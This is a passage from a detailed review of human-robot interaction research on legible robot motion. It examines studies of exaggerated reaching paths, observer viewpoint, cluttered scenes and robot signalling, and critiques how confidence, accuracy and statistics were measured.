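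So the cost in the formula differed from the one these people had in mind. Someone who thinks HERB has to keep its hand clear of the left-hand object will see the swing to the right as an ordinary way to reach for the right-hand one, and the swing still reveals the goal. That may be why HERB's exaggerated path could be both expected and easy to read.

These expectations may change quickly. In Dragan's follow-up, people first watched HERB reach directly for an object in a different place. They then saw both of the original paths and chose the one that better matched their expectations. This time 70 per cent chose the direct path. The thesis reports 16 participants and a p-value of .0251, but if 11 of 16 people had chosen the direct path, the p-value would be about .105. The reported value exactly matches 22 choices out of 32, so perhaps each person chose twice. If so, the choices were not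 independent and the evidence is weaker than it looks.

### The weaker gain for the human actor

The exaggerated path clearly helped people who watched the dot or HERB, but it helped those who watched the human actor less. People who watched the actor were usually right when they answered, but they answered later than the others. Dragan thinks this is because people have strong expectations of how humans move, so they lose confidence in their prediction as soon as a person moves a little oddly. If so, a human actor, or perhaps a very humanlike robot, should exaggerate less.

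The explanation is plausible, but the difference it explains may not be real. The analysis found no significant effect of the character and no sign that the benefit of exaggeration varied between characters. With about 41 people per video, though, it could easily have missed such a difference.

The table sets the two kinds of evidence side by side.

| Character | Path people rated as more expected | Path that helped people infer the goal |
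|---|---|---|
| Dot | Direct | Exaggerated |
| HERB | No advantage for the direct path | Exaggerated |
| Human actor | Direct, but with p = 0.28 | Exaggerated, by a smaller margin |

For the dot, people gave higher expectation ratings to the path that made the goal harder to infer. A researcher who used those ratings as a proxy for goal inference would have chosen the wrong path.

### A row of cups

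The work described so far used videos with two objects. *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, by Zhao, Shome and colleagues, used a real robot and a more crowded table. Each of the 30 participants sat facing Baxter, a two-armed robot designed to work near humans, with a row of 15 coloured cups between them and the robot. Ten of the cups were targets, five for each arm.

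People turned a pointer towards the cup they thought the robot was reaching for, instead of stopping the robot. The pointer recorded their guess throughout the movement, including any changes of mind. Zhao and colleagues counted a person as having settled on the right cup when the pointer entered that cup's zone for the last time. They also recorded when it came within one cup of the target, and within two. Tracking guesses continuously avoids most of the problem of cautious observers answering later than hasty ones.

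Baxter used five kinds of path, and every reach lasted 8 seconds:

- a straight line, with the hand pointing at the target
- the same straight line, with the hand pointing down
- an exaggerated curve, with the hand pointing at the target
- an overhead path, common in factories, on which the hand moves to a position above the cup while pointing down
- the path that changes the joint angles least

Each person watched 150 reaches, in three blocks of 50. People settled on the right cup earliest when the hand moved in a straight line and pointed at the target. The exaggerated curve came second. The path with the smallest change in joint angles was generally the hardest to read, especially early on. That path is efficient for the motors, but the hand often went past the cup and came back.

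The two straight paths differ only in where the hand points, and people settled on the target significantly earlier with the pointing hand in all three blocks. A robot can therefore make its goal clearer without taking a longer path.

Zhao and colleagues compared the paths in three blocks and on three measures, and the curve and the straight pointing path did not differ significantly in any of the nine comparisons. So the curve brought no detectable benefit. They were surprised that it didn't come first, and suggest that it confuses people in a crowded scene, but their results don't show that it did harm.

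The 2013 model would not predict much benefit here either, except for the cups at the ends of the row, which have another cup on only one side. Zhao and colleagues plotted the results for each cup but did not test whether the curve helped more at the ends.

The plots show that when the cups were near the middle, people often turned the pointer too far and had to bring it back. Zhao and colleagues think people may have been following the arm rather than predicting where it would go. If so, some of the pointer data measure tracking instead of inference.

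People also improved with practice, especially on the joint-angle path, but that path never became as easy to read as the straight pointing path. Since Baxter replayed the same recordings in every block, people may have learned those particular movements. They would have less to memorize if the robot planned each reach anew.

How people give their answers can also affect the size of the differences. Zhao and colleagues used a web interface in a pilot and found a larger gap between the best and worst paths than with the physical pointer. They attribute the smaller gap with the pointer to lower mental effort. If they are right, a worker who is busy with something else could benefit more from legible motion than an observer who is only watching.

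### How people reach when someone is watching

Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, tested whether people themselves exaggerate. Fourteen people reached for one of two bottles 5 cm apart. In one condition, the experimenter sat across the table and pretended to work on a laptop. In the other, the experimenter watched, and participants tried to show through movement alone which bottle they wanted.

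When participants were trying to communicate, their reaches lasted 750 milliseconds on average instead of 650. Their hands opened widest earlier, at 59 per cent of the way through the movement instead of 71. Many also changed their grip, typically grasping the nearer bottle from the front or side and the farther one from the top or the opposite side.

The participants rarely exaggerated the path. The researchers looked for noticeable deviations, of about 15 cm, and saw them in only some people, when one bottle partly blocked the way to the other or the view of it. Video can't show very small detours, and an earlier psychology experiment had measured deviations of up to 1.6 cm. Two people in the pilot exaggerated a good deal, but they already knew about the research.

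Kebüde and colleagues then gave these four cues to a simulated robot arm in every combination. With three object arrangements and two possible targets, this made 96 videos. Thirty people watched all of them, stopped each one when they were sure of the target, and named it. A gift card for one of the top scorers encouraged both speed and accuracy.

This study reverses the time-and-accuracy score, so lower is better. A correct answer scores the fraction of the video the person had watched, and a wrong answer scores 1. The table rearranges the published averages to show the effect of adding exaggeration to each combination of the other cues.

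| Other cues in the reach | Without exaggeration | With exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Longer duration | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Earlier hand opening | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Longer duration, earlier opening | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Changed grasp | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Changed grasp, longer duration | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Changed grasp, earlier opening | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| All three | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Exaggeration made the score worse in all four rows without a changed grasp, by about 0.09 on average, but made little difference when the grasp changed. Combining all four cues gave the best score, but the reach without exaggeration scored almost as well, so the result is mostly due to the other cues.

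The analysis treats all 2,880 answers as independent although each person gave 96 of them, so the p-values are less convincing than they look, but the pattern is too regular to dismiss.

Exaggeration hurt here but had helped in 2013, even though both studies used two objects close together and let observers stop the video. Kebüde and colleagues point out that their observers saw the arm from a single viewpoint, on a flat screen that made depth hard to judge, and that the arm exaggerated only sideways, away from the other object. Nikolaidis and colleagues designed their planner around the same concern about viewpoint. However, the 2013 observers also watched on a screen, so poor depth perception can't be the whole explanation.

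The size of the detour may also matter. Kebüde and colleagues took the robot's path from one of the participants who had shown all four cues. If that person's detour was around the 15 cm that counted as noticeable, it was three times the gap between the bottles, which may be more than a moderate exaggeration.

Another possibility is that observers expect a detour to have a practical purpose, which would also explain why the grasp mattered so much. A wide approach makes sense if the hand is going to take the bottle from the far side. If the hand then takes it in the usual way, the detour has no obvious purpose, and observers may wonder what the robot is doing. This would fit the interviews about HERB, in which people expected a swing to the right when they could think of a practical reason for it. Neither study tested the idea directly.

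### Different arms and different clocks

The best path should depend on the kind of arm if people's expectations do. In *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion*, Bodden, Rakita and colleagues (2016) compared several ways of generating arm motion in experiments with people, and found that how the methods compared depended on the arm's design and the measure of success. Kebüde and colleagues summarize the study as showing that no method was best overall, and that simple and straight motions could be as expressive as exaggerated ones, depending on how humanlike the robot was.

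The choice of measure can reverse a result. According to a short review, *[Paper Review] Evaluating Intent-Expressive Robot Arm Motion* (2023), Bodden and colleagues measured both the absolute and the relative time, or stretch of path, that people needed to predict the robot's intent correctly. Suppose people identify the goal 2.4 seconds into a 4-second direct reach and 2.5 seconds into a 5-second exaggerated one. The direct reach is better by 0.1 seconds in absolute time, but the exaggerated reach is better in relative time, because people needed to see only 50 per cent of it, compared with 60 per cent of the direct reach.

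Time in seconds matters to someone waiting to pick up the other cup. Relative time is more useful for measuring how much information a path contains, regardless of the robot's speed.

The same problem affects one of Kebüde and colleagues' cues, longer duration. Their score is the fraction of the video an observer needs to see, so a longer reach can score better without helping observers infer the goal any sooner. If an observer needs 1 second in either case, stretching the video from 2 seconds to 2.3 improves the score from 0.50 to 0.43. This could account for some of the apparent benefit of a longer duration. Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem by making every reach last 8 seconds, but the hand then has to move faster on a longer path, and observers might use that speed as a cue.

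After comparing planners in earlier work, Bodden, Rakita and colleagues built one, described in *A flexible optimization-based method for synthesizing intent-expressive robot arm motion* (2018). It searches for a path that meets the task's requirements and makes the robot's intent clear, and users can plug in different theories of how viewers interpret motion. In experiments on real and simulated robots, people collaborated better when the robot used this planner than when it used other methods, including the best available at the time. The choice of theory affected how well they collaborated, much as the interviews about HERB would suggest.

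### Ratings of expectation and ratings of clarity

In the 2013 experiment, people who already knew the goal rated one path as more expected, but different people inferred the goal better from another path. The model predicts this disagreement between predictability and goal inference. The experiment provides little evidence about rated clarity, because nobody rated how clear the motion was.

Zhao and colleagues and Kebüde and colleagues recorded people's guesses but did not ask them to rate the motion. The straight pointing reach was the easiest to read in one study and the reach with all four cues in the other, but we cannot tell whether observers would also have called them the clearest. Some people might well have rated Kebüde and colleagues' exaggerated reach highly, since it moves so visibly away from the wrong bottle.

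In Liu and colleagues' two-target experiment, accuracy and rated intuitiveness rose together up to the medium weight. This is some evidence that the measures agree when legibility increases moderately, but the experiment only tested a dot on a screen.

In their first experiment, Kebüde and colleagues asked the 14 people who were reaching how much they had changed their movements in order to communicate. One said significantly, six a little, six not much, and one not at all. None mentioned the timing of their hand opening, although it had changed for all of them. If people can miss a change in their own movements, observers' ratings may also not reflect some of the cues they use to infer a goal.

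## When does exaggeration start to confuse people?

A small swing away from the wrong cup can help an observer infer the goal. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa tested how large the swing can get before it stops helping, because their planner keeps enlarging the swing unless something limits it. In their experiments with a moving dot, larger swings helped people up to a point. Beyond that, people did no better and were more inclined to believe that the dot wasn't heading for either goal.

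### Why the planner keeps going

The planner starts with the most direct path and changes it a little at a time, always in the direction that raises the model legibility score fastest. It would stop if no small change could raise the score further, but with two goals and squared velocity as the cost, some small change always can.

The earlier worked example, with the true goal at (1, 3) and the other at (−1, 3), shows why. Suppose that covering a distance $d$ costs at least $\frac{1}{2}d^2$, as it does with squared velocity and one unit of time. The model observer's probability for the true goal then depends only on $x$, the hand's distance to the right of the start:

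$$P(G^*) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-2x)}$$

A third of the way along the direct path, where $x$ is 0.33, the probability is 0.66. It rises to 0.88 at $x = 1$ and 0.998 at $x = 3$. Moving the hand farther out always raises the probability at least slightly, and the score has no penalty for the extra distance, so the planner keeps pushing the path outwards. In Dragan and Srinivasa's example, the path's cost kept climbing over the 1,000 rounds of optimization they plotted.

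They trace the problem to the gap described earlier: the model observer never concludes that the robot is malfunctioning or doing something else entirely.

### A cap on the path's cost

Their solution is to limit how costly the path may become:

$$C(\xi) \le \beta$$

They call the set of paths under this cap a *trust region*, because it is where they trust the observer model. While the path's cost is below $\beta$, the planner works as before. Once the cost reaches $\beta$, the planner removes the part of each step that would raise it and corrects any small overshoot. The path can still become more legible by changing shape at the same cost.

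For a detour of a given shape, the extra cost rises with the square of its width, so doubling the extra cost makes the detour only about 1.4 times as wide. Raising the cap $\beta$ from 40 to 320, the largest value in the experiment, allows a detour roughly three times as wide.

Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that the cap only keeps the planner away from paths where the observer model is likely to be wrong, and doesn't fix the model itself. The model can't show which paths those are, so they had to find out from people.

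### Seven sizes of detour

The main experiment used a dot that moved towards one of two goals. The planner produced seven paths, one with no room for exaggeration and six with cost caps of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. Dragan and Srinivasa label the first path $\beta = 0$ for simplicity, although even the direct path has some cost.

The researchers recruited 320 people through Mechanical Turk and analysed 297 answers, or about 42 for each path. Each person watched one 28-second video, stopped it when they felt confident, and named the goal. The researchers calculated a score based on time and accuracy.

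The size of the cap clearly affected scores (p < .001). Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) report that it accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 2 per cent for the choice of path in the first experiment. This comparison makes the effect in the second experiment look a little larger than it should, because that experiment used only the dot and covered a much wider range of detours.

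Every path with a cap of 20 or more scored significantly better than the direct path. The average score was highest at a cap of 40. It didn't fall significantly after that, even at 320, though the researchers had expected it to.

This doesn't prove that the widest detour was just as good. The researchers could only just rule out a drop of 2.81 points between 40 and 320 (p = .05), so they could easily have missed a smaller one. The plotted averages suggest that the score is the number of seconds left in the video, which would make 2.81 points a tenth of the scale.

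The distribution of scores was more informative than the averages. With the largest cap, hardly anyone stopped the video in the middle to name the goal. According to the 2014 paper, the great majority stopped it near the beginning, and nearly all the others waited until the end.

The stop button helps explain how a strange path could score so well. A path with a high cap swings out early, which strongly hints at the goal. Someone who recognizes the goal from this stops the video, names it and gets nearly full marks without seeing how far out the dot goes. Only people who hesitate see the rest, and they have to wait until the dot comes back. Averaging the early and late answers therefore shows almost nothing about the middle of the path.

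### Stopping the video halfway

Dragan and Srinivasa therefore ran a follow-up with 90 people and the paths labelled 0, 40 and 320. This time everyone watched the first half. They named the goal, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and rated how strongly they believed the dot was heading for neither goal.

Confidence and the share of correct answers were both higher at 40 than at 0 or 320. The researchers combined the two into one score for the statistical test, so a confident wrong answer counted against a path. This score differed significantly across the three paths (p = .03).

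The paper reports t(57) = 2.43 and p = 0.45 for the comparison that shows higher confidence at 40, but these values can't both be right. A t-value of that size normally gives a p-value of about .02, or just under .05 after correction for comparing three groups, so 0.45 may be a misprint for .045. The 2014 paper also prints 0.45.

The ratings for "neither goal" don't have this problem. People who watched the widest detour believed much more strongly that the dot was heading for neither goal than people who watched the path capped at 40 did (t(57) = 5.7, p < .001). With about 30 people in each group, the difference is about 1.5 standard deviations, compared with 0.6 for confidence.

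| Measure | Result at 320 compared with 40 |
|---|---|
| Time-and-accuracy score, with people stopping the video themselves | No significant fall |
| Share of right answers at the halfway point | Lower, but with no separate test reported |
| Confidence at the halfway point, combined with accuracy | Lower by about 0.6 standard deviations |
| Belief that the dot was heading for neither goal | Higher by about 1.5 standard deviations |

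In this case, the ratings showed confusion that the timed score missed, so a researcher with only the timed score would have concluded that the widest detour was harmless.

However, the follow-up both added ratings and made everyone answer at the halfway point, when the widest detour was most puzzling. Part of the improvement came from the timing, since the share of right answers also fell once people had to answer there. But according to the plotted results, at least about 80 per cent of people in every group still named the right goal. The question about "neither goal" let people express a belief that the choice between two goals could hardly show. Someone who thinks the dot is going somewhere else but has to choose will probably still pick the nearer goal, which was the right one.

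The study shows the value of asking about confidence and about other explanations. But nobody rated how clear the motion was, so the study doesn't show whether a general clarity rating would have revealed the confusion.

### What a dot on a screen cannot show

The best cap in this experiment was 40, but that number, like the model legibility score, depends on the units of measurement and has no meaning outside this scene. The overall pattern is more useful. Some exaggeration helped, more brought no further benefit, and a great deal made people doubt what the dot was doing.

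Even the shape may differ for a robot arm. People expected the dot to go straight, so a detour had only one obvious purpose. People may expect an arm to take a detour for practical reasons, as the interviews about HERB showed. They might tolerate a wider swing from an arm than from a dot, or think the arm can't reach any other way.

Dragan and Srinivasa also ran their planner on an arm with seven joints. The hand traced curves similar to the dot's, but they advise caution because they don't know what people expect of such an arm. They are especially doubtful about arms that look less human.

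There was also nothing else on the screen, so "neither goal" could only mean that the dot was going to an empty spot or had gone wrong. In the experiment, a wide detour made people unsure of the goal. On a real table, it could lead towards a third object, and people might then wrongly name that object with complete confidence.

Finally, the video was slow and nothing depended on the viewer's answer. Someone clearing a table with a robot has a second or two to decide, and a moment's doubt may make them pull their hand back.

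### A goal in the middle

Even a small detour can mislead people. When the goal is the middle of three cups, a small swing to one side suggests an outer cup.

In this example, three cups sit at (−2, 3), (0, 3) and (2, 3), and the robot reaches for the middle one from (0, 0). The model observer uses path length as the cost and starts by giving each cup a probability of 0.33. The table compares two possible positions early in the reach.

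| Position of the hand | Left cup | Middle cup (the goal) | Right cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), on the direct path | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| (1, 1), on a detour to the right | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.56 |

The direct path makes the middle cup only slightly more probable, but the detour makes the right-hand cup clearly the most probable. In the two-cup example, the same detour to (1, 1) was clearly worthwhile.

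Dragan and Srinivasa's planner therefore leaves the path to a middle goal straight, and the scene limits how legible the reach can be. To make the goal clearer, the robot has to use something other than the path of its hand. In Zhao and colleagues' row of cups, for example, pointing the hand at the target helped people infer the goal without any detour.

Obstacles cause another difficulty. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's simulations, an obstacle stood beside the direct path, and the cost included a penalty for going near it. The planner still moved the path closer to the obstacle than an observer would expect, because that side was farther from the wrong goal. A person might well mistake this signal for carelessness, though the researchers did not test the path on people.

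### Twenty objects on a table

*Through the Clutter*, presented in May 2025, reports an experiment on crowded scenes. Forty people watched real Baxter robots reach for objects on two tables, one with five objects side by side and the other with 20 bunched together. The robot stopped during each reach, and people ranked the five objects they thought it was most likely reaching for.

The researchers compared two planners. The first, by Bodden, Rakita and colleagues, kept the hand high until it was above the target and then lowered it. In the second, which was their own, the target pulled the hand closer and every other object pushed the hand away. The push exaggerated the motion by bending the path away from the wrong objects.

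On the table with five objects, the two planners did about equally well. On the cluttered table, which had 20, people's first choices were closer to the right object with the new planner, both early in the reach (p < .001) and later (p < .05). But with both planners, people did significantly worse on the cluttered table than on the five-object one. Some of that drop was inevitable, because the chance of a random guess being right falls from one in five to one in 20.

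According to the published formula, the new planner weakens its push in clutter, multiplying the force by 1.0 for the tidy table and 0.06 for the cluttered one. This may help with the problem of the middle goal, since a strong push away from one object would often send the hand towards another. However, *Through the Clutter* did not compare different strengths of push, so we don't know whether the weaker push led to the better guesses.

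People criticised both planners, including the one that helped them more. Asked how to improve the motion, they overwhelmingly wanted smoother movements than the new planner produced. They found sharp turns confusing, and many suggested straight lines. Some also disliked how the other planner made the hand hover. The sudden stops that the researchers used to collect guesses confused people too, so the test itself may have caused some of the complaints.

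These are answers to an open question, not ratings of each planner, and people wanted different things. But the answers suggest that a motion can improve people's guesses about the goal and still contain turns they find confusing.

### Exaggeration that the observer cannot see

Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016) give an example of why the observer's viewpoint matters. A robot arm swings to the right to show that it is reaching for the right-hand bottle. The swing is obvious from across the table, but someone sitting beside the arm barely notices it because they see it almost end-on.

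The planner projects the path and the goals onto a flat picture of what the observer sees, then calculates the path's cost in that picture. From the side, the farther bottle appears higher up, so the planner makes the hand swing upwards instead of to the right. The two paths have the same real cost, but each is less legible from the other viewpoint. A robot may be unable to exaggerate clearly for everyone when people are on different sides of a table.

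To test the idea, Nikolaidis and colleagues showed people a 22-second video of a dot moving towards one of two goals, seen from almost level with the surface. They stopped it after 6, 12 and 18 seconds, and each time people named the goal and rated their confidence. The score was the sum of the confidence ratings, with earlier answers weighted more and wrong answers counted as zero. Across 196 people, the path planned for the side view scored higher than the one planned for an all-seeing observer (p = .040). The difference was fairly small, about 0.3 standard deviations.

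Scores for both paths fell at the last stop. By then the dot had started down towards its goal, and several people wrote that it "appeared to be changing goals". They had taken upward movement to mean the farther goal, so they took downward movement to mean the opposite. A signal that helps early in the reach can therefore mislead people when the robot has to undo it. The researchers suggest moving the dot directly above the goal, then lowering it vertically. If people had stopped the video themselves, many would probably have answered before the dot turned, and the problem might not have shown up.

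#### A simulated arm

The effect was larger with a simulated arm, which people saw from the side or from a three-quarter angle. Among the 278 people analysed, 20 per cent of answers were right when the path was planned for an all-seeing observer, compared with 44 per cent when it was planned for the actual viewpoint (p < .001).

But 44 per cent is still low. If the arm had two bottles to choose from, as in the paper's illustrations, people would have been right half the time by guessing. The planner's path was better than the original, which misled most people, but only about as good as chance. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that changing the arm's path may not be enough from some viewpoints, and they suggest that the robot could also move its head and torso.

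The arm and the dot with the widest detour failed in different ways. Yammanuru and colleagues define illegible motion as motion that either delays a confident correct guess for as long as possible or quickly produces a confident wrong one. The widest detour was closer to the first kind, since people mostly named the right goal but were less sure of it. The arm, seen from the wrong place, was closer to the second. The clear path and the misleading one have the same cost, so cost can't be used to tell them apart.

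#### Motion behind an obstacle

An observer may also lose sight of the robot. Nikolaidis and colleagues model someone who knows how long the robot has been hidden and estimates where it might be. The hidden part of the path can't influence this person, so exaggerating there doesn't help. Their planner makes the robot go straight while it is hidden and exaggerate only where the observer can see it.

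They tested this with a dot that passed behind a grey area with a small window in it. One path went through the window. The other was planned for an observer who could see everything, and it exaggerated to the right and missed the window. Among 94 people, the path through the window scored higher (p = .010). The advantage appeared at the second of the three stops and almost disappeared once the dot had come out from behind the area, as the model predicted.

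*Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation* (Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni) applies the same principle to mobile robots such as restaurant waiters. Its planner uses each observer's position and facing direction to place the movements that reveal the robot's goal where that person can easily see them.

### Choosing how much to exaggerate

Few later studies seem to have varied the amount of exaggeration and tested the resulting motion on people. Kebüde and colleagues found that an exaggerated reach made people's guesses worse, but they tested only one size of detour, so their result doesn't show whether a smaller one would have helped.

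Liu and colleagues ran the study closest to the 2013 experiment, testing three weights for their legibility term. Accuracy never fell as the weight rose, so the study doesn't show at what point exaggeration becomes confusing. People also had to choose between two targets, so they couldn't answer that the dot was heading for neither.

Newer planners make the amount of exaggeration easier to adjust, but someone still has to choose it. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues point out that Legibility Diffuser, an earlier planner that also uses a diffusion model, requires hand-tuned weights and doesn't account for how ambiguous the scene is. Users of Shi and colleagues' adjustable system also have to set the level themselves.

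In their 2014 paper, Dragan and Srinivasa list how to choose the cap as an open problem. They suggest that a robot could learn it from the person it works with, or set it based on how ambiguous the scene is, as measured by the legibility score of the direct path. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues' switching planner partly follows the second suggestion, using ambiguity to decide whether to exaggerate but not how much.

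## Can observers be right but unsure, or sure but wrong?

Observers can name a robot's goal correctly without being very sure of it, as many did when Dragan and Srinivasa stopped the motion halfway through the widest detour. Observers can also be sure but wrong, which is usually worse because they may step in front of the robot, while someone who is right but unsure loses a moment waiting.

*Calibration* is psychologists' term for the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. Observers who say they are 70 per cent sure are well calibrated if they are right seven times in ten. To check this, researchers need a confidence rating and a scored answer for the same motion. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) reports both. In that study, one kind of signal made people right more often but no more confident. People who saw no signal were fairly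 sure and mostly wrong.

### Predicting a robot dog's next move

The researchers showed 210 people short online videos of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. Spot was at a crosswalk, passing a pedestrian, turning, or starting to move. In each situation, it followed the same basic path in every video, and only its signals differed. It could show a phrase such as "TURNING LEFT" on a display, speak the same phrase, use lights, or move its body.

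For the body signals, Spot leaned or moved its arm to one side before turning, stretched forward before moving ahead, and bowed, crouched or sat to give way. These signals are *expressive motion*, movement or posture added to communicate something. The researchers chose them from earlier work on animation and on submissive robot postures, and did not optimize them for legibility. Some videos had no signal, and others had two signals that agreed or conflicted.

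Each person watched ten of the 78 videos, which lasted about 10 seconds on average. After each one, they chose from six options what Spot would do next and rated their confidence in that answer from 1 to 7. They also rated how much they would trust Spot to move safely around people.

| Signal | Right predictions | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 14% | about 4.7 |
| Body movement | about 44% | about 4.2 |
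| Audio | about 82% | above 5.5 |
| Text | about 88% | above 5.5 |

Body movement roughly tripled the share of correct predictions, but average confidence fell by half a point. Cohen and colleagues list this small drop among the statistically significant differences. They count the body-movement result as support for their first hypothesis, but they had also predicted higher confidence and trust as part of that hypothesis, and neither rose.

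Accuracy and confidence both went up with text and audio. A researcher who had only the confidence ratings would have correctly identified text and audio as the two best signals, but would have concluded that body movement was worse than no signal.

Trust was even less closely related to whether people correctly predicted what Spot would do next. Their predictions ranged from almost always wrong to almost always right, but average trust rose only from about 4.5 without a signal to just over 5 with text or audio, and none of the differences between signals was significant.

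### Were the right people unsure?

The average of 4.2 combines right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show that the people who read Spot's body correctly were unsure. Very different patterns could produce the same average. The table gives three made-up examples, each with 44 per cent of answers right.

| Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | Mean over all answers |
|---|---|---|
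| 5.6 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 3.6 | 4.7 | 4.2 |

In the first row, people can tell fairly well whether they have understood Spot, and a pedestrian who hasn't will know to be careful. In the last row, the people who misread Spot are the most confident. Cohen and colleagues report averages for each signal, which can't distinguish between these cases, but their data could, because everyone rated their confidence right after each prediction.

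The no-signal result is firmer in this respect. Only about 14 per cent of those answers were right. Even if every right answer had received the top rating of 7, the wrong ones would have had to average about 4.3 for the overall mean to reach 4.7. So people who were wrong gave ratings above the middle of the scale, on average.

The confidence ratings weren't far above the midpoint, however. A rating of 4 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular probability, and some people may choose the middle of a scale when they have no idea. "Fairly sure" is about the strongest description the ratings support.

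### What counted as a right answer

The six options were turning left, turning right, moving straight ahead, letting the pedestrian go ahead, stopping or remaining stopped, and "other". Someone who chose among them at random would be right about 17 per cent of the time, so people who saw no signal did no better than chance. They probably weren't choosing at random, though. Most people would expect something ordinary, such as a walking robot continuing to walk, and that evidently wasn't the answer the researchers counted as correct.

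Cohen and colleagues don't explain how they decided which answer was correct. It may have been whatever Spot went on to do, or whatever the signal was meant to announce. The difference matters most for the videos without a signal. If nothing in those videos indicated whether Spot would turn left or right, low accuracy was inevitable. Confidence of 4.7 would still be too high, but the observers' mistake would be failing to notice that they had no evidence, rather than misreading a motion.

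The instructions may have contributed, because participants first saw a diagram that introduced the robot and its signals. Someone who knows that Spot can signal a turn might reasonably take no signal to mean it will go straight. They would then be fairly confident but wrong whenever Spot turned without signaling.

Two of the options also overlap. A robot that sits down at a crosswalk has stopped, and it is also letting the pedestrian go ahead. If only one of those answers counted, some of the people marked wrong had understood Spot correctly and had good reason to feel sure. *Expressing Robot Incapability* (2018), a study of how robots can show that they are unable to do a task, avoided a similar problem. When a robot failed to lift a cup, the researchers accepted both "the cup is too heavy" and "the robot is too weak" as correct explanations, because the motion was not meant to distinguish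 between them.

The scoring could have a large effect if few videos lacked a signal. The 2,100 viewings average about 27 for each of the 78 videos. If each of the four situations had one no-signal video, the 14 per cent would come from roughly 108 answers, and a questionable answer key for one of those four videos could shift it by up to 25 percentage points.

Text, by contrast, had an advantage because someone who has just read "TURNING LEFT" only has to find "Turn Left" in the list, which makes the task close to a reading test. The researchers also enlarged the display in the videos, and they acknowledge that online videos may make explicit signals seem more effective than they would be in person.

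The comparison between body movement and no signal is probably more reliable than either score alone. If the same answers counted as correct for both, a strict answer key would have lowered both scores and wouldn't easily explain a gap of 30 percentage points. Nobody had optimized the postures, so this gap is not the largest that body movement could produce. A clearer lean might raise both accuracy and confidence.

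The drop in confidence is easier to question. Each person saw a mixture of signals, so someone who had just read a plain announcement may have rated a lean lower by comparison. People who saw only body movements might have given higher ratings.

### Signals that agree and signals that conflict

When Spot gave two explicit signals at once and they agreed, such as text and audio, average confidence was highest, at about 6.1, but accuracy was no higher than with one. People were right more than 80 per cent of the time, so this isn't obviously overconfidence. But a designer who relied on confidence ratings might add a loudspeaker to a robot that already has a text display, without making people's answers more accurate.

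Cohen and colleagues expected confidence and trust to fall when signals conflicted, for example when Spot leaned left under the words "TURNING RIGHT". Their statements about confidence seem inconsistent at first. In the results, they write that conflicts lowered confidence, and did so more when body movement contradicted an explicit signal than when two explicit signals contradicted each other. But in the discussion, they write that conflicts did not reduce confidence relative to the videos with no signal.

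Both statements can be true if conflicting signals left people less sure than agreeing signals did, but about as sure as no signal did. This fits the results, because the conflicting signals aren't listed among the conditions that differed significantly from the no-signal videos. But the study doesn't show that conflicting signals make people less sure than no signal does.

It is also unclear what accuracy means here. If the display shows a right turn while the robot's body leans left, at least one signal is misleading, and the researchers have to decide which to count as correct. The accuracy score then mostly reflects which signal people believed. Someone who trusts the display over the lean could be quite confident, and whether that confidence is justified depends on what the robot does next.

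*Examining the legibility of humanoid robot arm movements in a pointing task* (Lúčny, Antonj and colleagues, 2025) tested a milder conflict. A humanoid robot, NICO, reached towards one of seven unmarked places on a touchscreen set into a table. In some trials it only turned its head towards the target, in others it only moved its arm, and in others it did both. In the conflicting trials, it reached for one place and looked slightly to one side of it. The arm stopped after 60 or 80 per cent of its path. At a beep, the participant had two seconds to touch the place they thought it was heading for.

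Twenty-eight people took part, and the researchers measured how far each touch was from the true target. Unlike a right-or-wrong score, this distance distinguishes a near miss from a wild guess. The error averaged 121 mm when the arm stopped at 60 per cent of its path and 85 mm at 80 per cent (p < .001). Some of this improvement could be due to practice, because everyone did the shorter reaches first.

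When the motion stopped at 60 per cent, gaze alone led to smaller errors than the arm alone, but at 80 per cent it led to larger ones. Gaze and arm together were better than either alone at both stopping points. When people had to rely on the arm, they tended to touch too far to the side and too close to the robot, and the robot's gaze helped correct the sideways error.

People answered fastest when they saw only NICO's gaze, although they were more accurate when they also saw the arm. Practice can't explain the speed, because the gaze-only trials came first. Gaze may simply have been easier to interpret, since people can follow the direction of the head but have to imagine the rest of a half-finished reach. The fast answers therefore don't show that people were more confident, which would have made this another case of people being surest when they were not most accurate.

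Nobody in the study rated their confidence. The conflicting trials, in which the robot looked towards one place while its hand moved towards another, would have been the most relevant to confident misreading, but neither the paper nor Lúčny and colleagues' conference poster reports how people did on them. The published results support combining gaze and pointing when the two agree.

### Forethought makes people surer

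Animators have long had characters look at an object or draw back slightly before acting on it. Takayama, Dooley and Ju (2011), in *Expressing Thought*, tested whether this makes a robot easier to read. Dooley, an animator at Pixar, made clips of PR2, a two-armed wheeled robot, about to do one of four things: open a door, deliver a drink, show a person into a room, or ask for help plugging itself in.

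In one version, PR2 made only the movements the task required. In the other, it first showed forethought by looking towards what it was about to deal with, shifting slightly forwards or backwards, and raising or lowering its torso a little. At the door, for instance, it looked around the handle and scratched its head.

Each of the 273 viewers saw clips either with forethought or without it. The clips stopped before the main action. Viewers wrote down what they thought the robot was trying to do, then rated how sure they were from 1 to 7.

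Forethought raised viewers' average sureness from 5.20 to 5.69 (p < .0001). The published test seems to treat each viewer's four ratings as independent, but even if each viewer's four ratings had been identical, the p-value would still be about .01.

The written answers did not improve significantly (p = .37). If the groups were about equal in size, the difference works out to about 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5. So forethought made people more sure, and any gain in accuracy was probably small.

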